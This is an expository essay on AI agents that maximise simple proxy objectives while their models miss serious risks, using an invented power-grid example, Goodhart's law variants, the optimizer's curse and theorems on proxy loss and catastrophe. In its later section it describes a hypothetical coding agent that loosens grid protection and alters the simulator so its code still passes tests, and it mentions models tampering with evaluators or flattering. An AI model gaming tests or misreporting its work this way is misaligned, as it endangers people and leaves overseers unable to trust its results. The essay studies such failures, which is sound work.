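# How an AI agent should pursue a simple objective when its model may miss serious risks

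## What is the problem, and what ideas are needed to state it?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to pursue an objective supplied by its designers. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict how well each course of action would serve that objective. The objective usually covers a small part of what people care about, because nobody knows how to write all of it down, and the model leaves out some of the ways things can go wrong. These omissions hardly matter for much everyday work, but they matter a great deal when an action that scores well on the stated objective seriously damages something that neither the objective nor the model includes.

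Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), reinforcement learning, economics and the philosophy of decision have all asked how an agent should choose when its model may miss serious risks. They use different terms, so some definitions are needed first. A *coarse objective* is a simple stated goal that covers only part of what people care about.

### Four plans for a power grid

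The following example and its numbers are invented, but the setting comes from a story in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) about a coding agent at an electricity company. An agent manages the settings of a regional grid for the coming month. It can leave them as they are, retune them a little, retune them a lot, or loosen the protection, meaning the thresholds at which equipment disconnects itself when sensor readings become dangerous. The month may be routine, a piece of equipment may have a hidden fault, or one failure may start to overload neighbouring equipment, which is how a cascade (a blackout that spreads across a region) begins.

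| Plan | Routine (97%) | Hidden fault (2%) | Cascade (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small retuning | 20 | 18 | 10 | 19.86 |
| Large retuning | 35 | 10 | −200 | 32.15 |
| Loosen protection | 60 | −40 | −2000 | 37.4 |

The numbers under the three worlds measure *true utility*, which is how good the outcome is by everything the designer cares about, in arbitrary units. Leaving the grid alone counts as zero in all three worlds because the example assumes that the existing protection would contain a fault or a cascade. The example also assumes that the agent's plan affects what happens in each world but not how likely that world is.

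The last column is *expected utility*, the average of a plan's utilities weighted by the probabilities of the worlds:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w)\,U(a, w)$$

For loosening protection, this gives 0.97 × 60 − 0.02 × 40 − 0.01 × 2000 = 37.4. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, describes the orthodox theory, under which an agent should choose the plan with the highest expected utility. An agent that ranks plans only by this average is *risk-neutral*. A *risk-averse* agent will sometimes choose a safer plan whose average is the same or lower.

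The risk-neutral agent loosens the protection even though its model includes the cascade and its objective counts the full loss of 2,000. It does this because a 1% chance of losing 2,000 is an average loss of only 20, and the gain in routine months is larger. Small retuning beats doing nothing in all three worlds.

### Proxies and optimisation pressure

A real utility company would not have the whole table to give the agent. Suppose it scores the agent on running costs in ordinary months. Then the coarse objective is the routine column alone, and the plans score 0, 20, 35 and 60 whatever the true state of the world. A *proxy* is a function that an agent maximises in place of true utility. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It distinguishes a "gold" reward, which encodes human preferences and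 which nobody observes directly, from a proxy reward fitted to comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two answers.

In general, the agent selects a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a policy as a function from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each possible next action. A grid policy might be to loosen protection in calm weather and retune a little otherwise. When there is only one decision to make, a policy is just one of the four plans, or a set of probabilities over them.

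*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly behaviour is selected for a high proxy score. More training raises it, and so does a wider search. A common way to quantify it is to ask how far the agent's policy has moved from a *base policy*, a trusted or ordinary way of behaving such as the habits of human operators. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) of the new distribution *P* from the base distribution *Q*:

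$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the operators would loosen protection in one case out of ten and the agent does so in five. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the base policy assigns zero probability.

In Aouad and colleagues' formulation, the agent gets the highest proxy score it can while keeping its divergence from the base policy within a fixed limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues have the agent maximise λ times its expected proxy score minus the divergence, and they interpret λ as the optimisation pressure. A system can also apply pressure without training, by drawing *n* answers from an unchanged model and keeping the one that scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing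 Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that the resulting divergence is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.4 for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Wahi also cautions against treating the divergence as a measure of danger, because a proxy can be accurate far from the base policy and badly wrong very close to it.

*Proxy failure*, a form of what many writers call Goodhart's law, occurs when true utility falls as an agent pushes the proxy higher. Whether this happens in the grid example depends on the probability of a cascade. Moving from large retuning to loosened protection raises the proxy from 35 to 60. If the probability of a cascade is 1%, expected true utility also rises, from 32.15 to 37.4. If it is 2% (with the routine world at 96%), expected true utility falls from 29.8 to 16.8.

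### Errors in the objective and errors in the model

An agent can choose a bad plan because of *objective error*, where its proxy objective omits or misweighs something that matters, or *model error*, where its model of the world omits or misjudges something that could happen.

The distinction matters because fixing one fault can leave the other in place. Suppose the true probability of the cascade is 2%, so that large retuning is the best plan, and the agent has both faults: it maximises the routine column, and its model contains no cascade. If the company gives the agent the true utilities but doesn't change its model, the agent expects 58 from loosening protection and 34.5 from large retuning, so it loosens protection. If the company instead corrects the model but keeps the proxy, loosening still scores 60, because the proxy doesn't count the losses from a cascade. The agent switches to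 large retuning only when the company makes both corrections.

A heavier penalty would not have helped the agent without a cascade in its model. Two million times zero is zero. *Epistemic Traps*, by Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), builds a general theory around cases of this sort. An agent's model is misspecified, in their definition, if for some action *a* even the best model it is able to represent differs from the truth:

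$$\min_{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big) > 0$$

Here *Q* is the real distribution of consequences and the *Q*<sub>θ</sub> are the candidates the agent can consider. If none of the candidates allows for a cascade, the divergence is infinite. An agent like this can settle into harmful behaviour that is rational under its model, because its own actions generate the data it learns from, and those data may never contradict the model. Xu and colleagues conclude from their theory and from experiments on six families of language models that safety depends on the agent's prior beliefs and does not vary continuously with the size of rewards.

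That is probably too strong as a general rule. If the grid agent assigns the cascade a probability of 0.1%, raising the loss for a cascade under loosened protection from 2,000 to about 24,000 does change its choice. But the designer would then be putting a false loss into the objective to offset the model's false probability, and would need to know the size of the model's error to choose that loss.

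*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy objective can differ from what people want. It can give the right things the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for the right concept, or apply the right measure over too narrow a domain. The routine column covers too narrow a domain. A company that measured reliability by counting outages would have the wrong measure, and one that included blackouts but priced them at a tenth of their cost would have the wrong weights.

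None of these gaps is dangerous by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could cause a civilisational disaster, argues that an omission does harm only in combination with a task, an environment and a set of available actions, and that investigators should trace a failure to its source before they blame the objective. For example, if loosened protection were not among the grid agent's options, the coarse objective would pick large retuning, which is also the best of the remaining plans at a 1% cascade probability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, describes a corresponding danger in the model, whose inaccurate forecasts can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

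The split goes back at least to the economist Knight (1921), who noted in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that a producer has to estimate both what people will want and what the production process will yield. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a similar division into a set of small test environments for learning agents. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. If the two differ, the environment poses a specification problem. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal may push a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. If the two are identical and the agent still fails, for instance because the layout has changed since training, the environment poses a robustness problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these environments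 with agents built on language models and keeps the same categories. Robustness problems include more than model error, though, since an agent can also fail through clumsy exploration.

The two errors also differ in what could remove them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* assumes that people could in principle spell out their own preferences given enough time, so a designer could remove uncertainty about the objective with more effort. Some uncertainty about how the world works could be removed the same way, but some comes from ignorance, which more careful writing cannot fix.

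### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Once both errors are corrected, the best plan depends on the probability of a cascade. If the probability of the hidden fault stays at 2% and the probability of a cascade is *p*, the expected utilities are 58 − 2060*p* for loosened protection, 34.5 − 235*p* for large retuning and 19.96 − 10*p* for small retuning. Loosened protection is therefore best when *p* is below about 1.3%, large retuning when *p* is between about 1.3% and 6.5%, and small retuning when *p* is higher.

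Nobody can estimate the probability of an event they have never observed that precisely. Suppose the operators have records of a hundred comparable months without a cascade. The chance of such a record is 37% if *p* is 1% and 27% if *p* is 1.3%. The record is good evidence against a *p* of 6.5%, under which its chance would be roughly 1 in 800, but it gives almost no evidence about whether *p* is above or below 1.3%. And the months are only comparable if the grid has not changed in the meantime.

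Knight sorted probabilities by their basis. The chance of throwing a six follows from how the die is made. Insurers calculate the chance that a building burns down from the records of many buildings, which they group by type as closely as they can. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory has neither basis, because the case is too unlike any other to tabulate, and has to act on an estimate. Knight reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not. The practical difference is that a firm can pool many known risks and treat the losses as a regular cost of business.

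One objection to drawing this line at all, which Knight half conceded, is that someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and then acts on them like any other odds. Decision theorists have since made this precise. Steele and Stefánsson explain that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of options are consistent in certain ways, one can always describe it as having probabilities and maximising expected utility. Such an agent will always have some probability for the cascade, but consistency doesn't make that probability a good one, since even someone who is almost certain that the moon is made of green cheese can satisfy every axiom of probability.

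*Deep uncertainty* is uncertainty in which no single set of probabilities is justified. Suppose one competent engineering team puts the probability of a cascade at 0.5% and another puts it at 5%. Loosening protection is the best plan at 0.5%, where it is worth 47.7, and the worst at 5%, where it is worth −45. RAND's guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include disagreement about how the system works and how to value the outcomes. The narrower sense is more useful for the grid, because a dispute about values belongs with the objective. Another common word is "ambiguity". *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses it when the distribution itself is in doubt, and reserves "Knightian uncertainty" for cases that warrant no probabilities at all.

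The engineers have at least thought of the cascade. *Unawareness* is not having a possibility in mind at all, so that it receives no probability. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, and she can put careful probabilities on both. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it cleared the cactus, but some other pest controls imported there went badly.) They count an agent as unaware of a possibility if, in that situation, it could not have taken the possibility into account without further evidence or reflection. This includes dangers that slipped someone's mind as well as those that science has yet to discover.

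When the grid agent is unaware of the cascade, its table has no cascade column, and the expected utilities of its options are 0, 19.96, 34.5 and 58. Loosened protection now leads the next-best option by 23.5, compared with about 5 for the agent whose model included the cascade at 1% probability. The agent cannot tell from the arithmetic that a column is missing.

When does a coarse objective lead to harm, given that the agent would have picked a good plan if it had fewer plans to choose from, and when is that harm a catastrophe? Could the company design an objective that allows for whatever it has left out? Can risk aversion protect an agent against a loss that its model does not contain? The agent could instead look for a plan that does tolerably under every defensible probability, but someone has to decide which probabilities are defensible and how much everyday value to give up. Searching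 less hard, or keeping changes to the grid small, requires no list of dangers, but it may also rule out the agent's best safe plans. The agent could also stop and ask an operator, but the operator may never have thought of a cascade either.

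## When does pursuing a simple objective make things worse?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." It covers several kinds of failure, not all of which leave anyone worse off, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

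*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy equals the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck. The student with the top mark in an exam is probably able, but probably also had a good day. Suppose ability and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then a student who scores 4 points above average is, in expectation, only 2 points above average in ability, and one who scores 6 above is only 3 above. Higher marks still indicate abler students, so with noise of this kind, selecting for a higher proxy never lowers expected true utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are.

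*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pushing the proxy to an extreme creates conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than someone would predict from its lower ones. Similarly, a small retuning of the grid improves the outcome of a cascade from 0 to 10, but a large one takes it to −200. An operator who had seen only small retunings might expect a large one to improve the outcome further.

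*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts to change the proxy and the action doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length will then produce longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant, because the models were too weak to manipulate their proxy. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists tampering with the evaluator alongside wordiness and flattery as ways models exploit the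 gap between proxy and goal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a correlation between proxy and goal doesn't prove that the policy with the best proxy score is the best policy, but also that stronger optimisation doesn't always do harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, which would make it safe however strongly it is optimised. They show that this is nearly impossible to achieve. If the agent may randomise freely, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

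The grid example shows why randomising matters. At a 1% cascade probability, the proxy (the routine column) ranks the four plans in the same order as expected true utility, so an agent restricted to those four always does better by choosing a plan with a higher proxy score. But an agent that can randomise could switch from small retuning to a coin toss between loosening protection and leaving the grid alone. That switch raises the proxy score from 20 to 30 and lowers expected true utility from 19.86 to 18.7. Unhackability is therefore a demanding condition, and this proxy fails it even though an agent that fully maximised the proxy would still choose the best plan.

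### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Regressional Goodhart affects an agent even when its objective is exactly right, because the agent has to estimate how well each plan would do. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest one, which is about 2.5 on average.

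Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. The expected overestimate is 0.85 with three plans and 1.54 with ten, so a wider search makes the winner look better without making it any better. To get these numbers, note that the highest of *n* estimates is below *v* only if all *n* of them are, which has probability *F*(*v*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of a single estimate and *f* its density. The mean of the highest estimate is therefore

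$$\int v\,n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)\,dv$$

The plans don't need to be equally good for the curse to operate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *V* for estimated values and *μ* for true values, and let *i*\* be the plan with the highest estimate and *i*′ the plan that is really best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_{i'}\;\ge\;V_{i'}-\mu_{i'}$$

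The left inequality holds because no plan is truly better than *i*′, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than *i*\*. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term is zero on average, so the overestimate for the chosen plan is at least zero on average.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the real differences between plans grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected overestimate for three plans worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. The agent picks the best of those three plans 73% of the time.

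A plan that falls short of its estimate doesn't necessarily leave the agent worse off. If all 100 plans are worth 0, it makes no difference which one the agent picks. But the agent loses out if it gave up a dependable plan worth 1 for one of these because it looked worth 2.5. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation about plans of that kind, which lowers noisy high estimates the most. Suppose the true values of such plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2.5 with noise of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.25, while an estimate of 2 with noise of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the agent should now prefer the second plan. Ben-Haim objects that this method needs a prior and the size of the noise, and it isn't clear where those come from.

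The remedy also won't do much about a gap in the agent's model. The grid agent whose model has no cascade overestimates small retuning by 0.1 and loosened protection by 20.6. These errors are systematic, because the agent overestimates a plan more when the plan would do more damage in the scenario its model leaves out. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion would still leave loosened protection ranked first.

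### What happens to the features a proxy ignores

The optimiser's curse comes from noise. An agent that measures everything perfectly can still do harm if its objective leaves something out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model to find out when. They describe the state of the world as a list of numbers *s* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*L*</sub>), one for each feature that people care about. For a grid these might be cheap running, reliability and safety margin. The model then adds the following:

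- Each feature *i* has a lower bound *b*<sub>*i*</sub>.
- A cost function *C* limits what is possible: a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. The cost function is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so everything people value competes for the same resources.
- True utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the features it includes, but it ignores at least one.

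The agent starts somewhere and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each feature, but an agent that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility first rises and later falls below its starting level. This eventually happens whichever two features the designers tell the agent to maximise.

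Their first theorem, proved by contradiction, is that if the agent's changes settle at some state, every feature the proxy ignores is at its lower bound in that state.

1. Suppose the agent has settled at a feasible state *s* where the proxy is at its maximum, but some ignored feature *k* is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce feature *k* by a small amount ε, small enough to keep it above the bound. Since cost is strictly increasing in every feature, the new state costs strictly less than *s* did, so there is now some slack in the constraint.
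3. The proxy has not changed, because it does not depend on *k*.
4. Since the cost function is continuous, the slack is enough to pay for an increase of some δ > 0 in a feature *j* that the proxy does include. The resulting state is still feasible.
5. The proxy is strictly increasing in *j*, so it is now higher than it was at *s*. But *s* was supposed to have the highest feasible proxy, which is a contradiction. Feature *k* must therefore have been at its lower bound, and the same argument applies to every other ignored feature.

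The argument depends mostly on its second step, that giving up an ignored feature always frees something the agent can spend. If maintaining a grid's safety margin took no resources, an agent that ignored the margin would have no reason to cut it, but real safety margins usually do take resources.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving a feature to its minimum might still be worthwhile if the other features improve enough. They therefore add the condition that, for every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this condition Compactness. A set is compact here if it contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if the agent keeps changing the world in one direction, it will eventually reach a state that is impossible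 or has utility below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for any proxy of this kind and any level *u*, however low, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility down to *u* or below, provided that the lower bound of an ignored feature is low enough.

Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong, and uses a small example to show it. There are two features, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is just *x*, neither feature can go below zero, and the constraint is

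$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

In the best feasible state, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. To maximise the proxy, the agent cuts *y* to 0, which leaves 2<sup>*x*</sup> ≤ 19 and so *x* ≈ 4.25. True utility is then also about 4.25, which is an improvement only if the agent started with less than that.

| Start | True utility at start | After raising *x* as far as possible with *y* unchanged | At the maximum of the proxy |
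|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The middle column shows one route the agent could take, and how a proxy can work well for a while. From (2, 2), the agent can raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*. After that, it can raise *x* only by reducing *y*, at a rate that climbs from about four units of *y* per unit of *x* at (4, 2) to about nineteen at the end. True utility counts the two equally, so it falls as soon as the agent starts reducing *y*. In total, the agent gives up 2 units of *y* for the last quarter of a unit of *x*.

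This example satisfies Compactness, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off because the lower bound at zero limits the damage. So Compactness is too weak to guarantee that maximising the proxy makes things worse than they were.

It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, and whether a proxy does harm shouldn't depend on whether utility has one. Suppose true utility were 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*x*+*y*)</sup>), which ranks all states exactly as *x* + *y* does but never falls below 0. With *u* = 0, the set includes every state that the cost function allows. Compactness ignores the lower bounds on features, so the set extends downwards without limit and is not compact. But the agent still ends up in the same corner, and from (3, 3) it still makes things worse.

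Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its lower bound. The theorem then implies that an agent maximising the proxy never reaches the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

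In the example, the best state with *y* = 0 is worth about 4.25. Minimal Balance holds from either starting state, but Actual Balance holds only at (3, 3). Switching to the utility function with a lower limit doesn't change where either condition holds, because both depend only on how the states rank.

Given the theorem, Actual Balance is only one step from the conclusion, so the argument depends mostly on whether Actual Balance holds in a given case. Neth expects it to hold because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is often some reason for the way things are. This seems plausible for many proxies, but it needs checking, as the grid example shows. In that example, we can treat protection as the ignored feature and loosened protection as its lower bound. Below a cascade probability of about 1.3%, loosening is the best plan, and neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance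 holds. Between about 1.3% and 2.8%, only Minimal Balance holds, so the agent misses the best plan but still does better than leaving the grid alone. Above about 2.8%, Actual Balance also holds, so an agent maximising the routine column does worse than no agent at all.

Neth also defines two measures of the loss from pursuing a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility the proxy leads to. In the example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.4 from either start, while actual proxy loss is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2). Finding out and maximising true utility is therefore worthwhile if doing so uses up less than about 2.4 in utility.

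### Speed, uncertainty and wrong weights

The theorem describes where the agent ends up but not how long it takes to get there. An agent that moves slowly, or that somebody switches off at (4, 2), may do only good. Neth notes that any claim about speed would need assumptions about the agent's route, which are deliberately left out of the model. Designers might limit the harm by replacing the proxy as conditions change or by stopping the agent once things get worse, but both require somebody to know whether true utility is rising or falling.

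The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each feature as an expected value, and the theorem still holds, but this loses information about which failures happen together. Suppose a town has two power lines and each is down 1% of the time. The expected number of working lines is 1.98 whether they fail independently or always at the same moment, but the town is dark 0.01% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. A model of expected features represents both cases the same way unless its designer included joint failure as a separate feature. The model also omits other people's reactions, so it doesn't cover adversarial Goodhart.

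Finally, the theorem covers only proxies that leave features out. A proxy might instead include every feature but weigh some of them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It considers the frontier of feasible states, where no feature can rise without another falling. It proves that for any state on this frontier, there is a proxy that rises with every feature and still leads the agent to an outcome no better than that state. In the paper's example, designers train a restaurant agent to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both would still have the agent sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

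In Neth's example, a proxy that counts *x* twice as heavily as *y* still leads to a true utility of about 6.47, against a maximum of 6.64. The agent cuts *y* to zero only when the proxy counts *x* at least 19 times as heavily. At least in this small example, including a feature with roughly the right weight is much safer than leaving it out. Cross and colleagues prove that badly weighted proxies exist, but do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

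## When is the result a catastrophe and not just a disappointment?

Neth's measures of proxy loss show how far an agent falls short of the best outcome or of the starting point, but they don't define how large a shortfall must be to count as a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase and an agent that blacks out a region both leave people worse off than having no agent would. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues propose a scale that separates the two cases.

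### From harm to catastrophe

The scale has two reference points. *Baseline value* is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, so an agent that achieves less than this does harm. *Orthogonal value* is the value people can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and whose distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. If *V*<sup>∅</sup> is baseline value and *V*<sup>⊥</sup> is orthogonal value, then performance *V* is *η-catastrophic* when

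$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

Here *η* lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as what share of the gap between the two reference points the agent destroys.

The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid where the designer wants to be near one square and far from another, both placed at random. People have already got close to the good square and would keep getting closer without an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the progress people would still make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores the designer's wishes is as likely to pass the bad square as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, even though that value is positive, because it has lost half the value people already had or would have gained without it.

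Researchers more often compare an agent with the best or worst possible performance. The highest possible total in this example is 10. Agents that achieve 8 and 7 both fall short of that, even though the first helps and the second does harm. The worst case is a poor comparison because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that do damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, as people do when they cut down a rainforest. That is catastrophic for the animals, but probably much better for them than an equally capable effort to torture them. The lowest possible total is −10, and on a scale from 7.8 down to −10, losing everything people had achieved would count as less than half a catastrophe.

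It is hard to judge on an abstract grid whether a fall to orthogonal value is a "catastrophe", so the paper uses the example of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city and brings in an AI agent to help. In a world of a billion cells and 440 types of block, a 12-symbol program can describe the distribution that makes every arrangement equally likely. A world drawn from that distribution will almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. It also won't contain the city the player would most detest, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. A program that short probably couldn't describe either the player's ideal city or the most detested one, so any distribution that simple would leave the player with nothing. This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language, since someone could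 contrive a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

In the power grid example, leaving the settings alone is the baseline, at 0. Suppose a month with the equipment in an arbitrary state would be worth −5,000. A cascade after the agent loosens protection is worth −2,000, which is 40% of the way from the baseline to that value. But the definition applies to expected performance, averaged over everything the designer is uncertain about before deployment. At a 1% cascade probability, loosening protection is worth 37.4, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree. Even at 5%, where it is worth −45, it is only 0.009-catastrophic. A company that worries about rare blackouts would have to apply the scale to individual outcomes as well as to the average.

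*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses absolute endpoints instead: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent loss of human influence over the future. A blackout from which the region recovers would not qualify. The relative scale is more useful for an agent with a limited job, but it doesn't directly measure whether people can recover. Permanent damage counts for more only because it lowers value for longer.

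### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about human preferences to keep it above a safety threshold. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the protection, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks if someone thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

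In the paper's model, a true reward function *r*\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is an entire history, such as everything that happens to the grid and its software over some period. The agent receives a proxy *r̂*, learns how its environment works, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The theorem uses an older pair of reference values. The first is the value of the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. The second, *V̄*, is the best true value one can expect when a capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about people's preferences or the environment. Marklund and colleagues later dropped this definition of catastrophe because it relies on assumptions about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

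Let *V*<sup>†</sup> be a safety threshold between these two values. If the agent's expected true reward is at least *V*<sup>†</sup>, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward, roughly the number of bits of information the proxy gives about what people want. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, *p* is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability that an agent with knowledge of its environment could bring that outcome about. Bern(*x*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the reward whose mean is *V̄*.

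Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, and attainability is one in a billion. The divergence is 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from.

1. There is an endless list of outcomes. Each is safe with probability 1% and attainable with probability one in a billion.
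2. We can model this by sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, of which the environment makes just one attainable.
3. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy needs a good top choice in every group.
4. A proxy with no information about the true reward would have a safe top choice in 1% of groups. Raising that probability to 50% in one group takes at least 2.33 bits of information about which of its outcomes are safe.
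5. Rewards are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with any other, and the total is a billion times 2.33 bits. Neglecting some groups to do better in others doesn't save anything, because the cost per group rises faster and faster with the probability of safety.

In effect, safe outcomes are rare and any particular one is probably unattainable, so the designer has to supply a contingency plan with a billion entries.

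### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

The bound is far more sensitive to attainability than to the rarity of safe outcomes. If the reference value were one in a million instead of 0.01, the bound would rise only to about 9 billion bits. If attainability were one in a thousand, the bound would fall to about 2,300 bits, the size of two or three sentences of plain text.

A very low attainability is plausible for a single history, but people value many histories equally, such as two months that differ only in the wording of a log entry. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes form known clusters, all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and different clusters have independent rewards. This version considers whether the agent can reach a cluster rather than a single outcome. They argue that clustering is unlikely to help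 much, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. If so, a cluster is as hard to reach as a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 billion bits.

The opposite assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose each cluster contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a billion. In an environment without chance, the agent could then reach any given cluster 63% of the time, and the bound would be less than 4 bits. Real clusters are probably somewhere in between. A grid agent can nearly always reach an outcome in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, but some of those outcomes involve a sabotaged simulator, so they are not all equally good.

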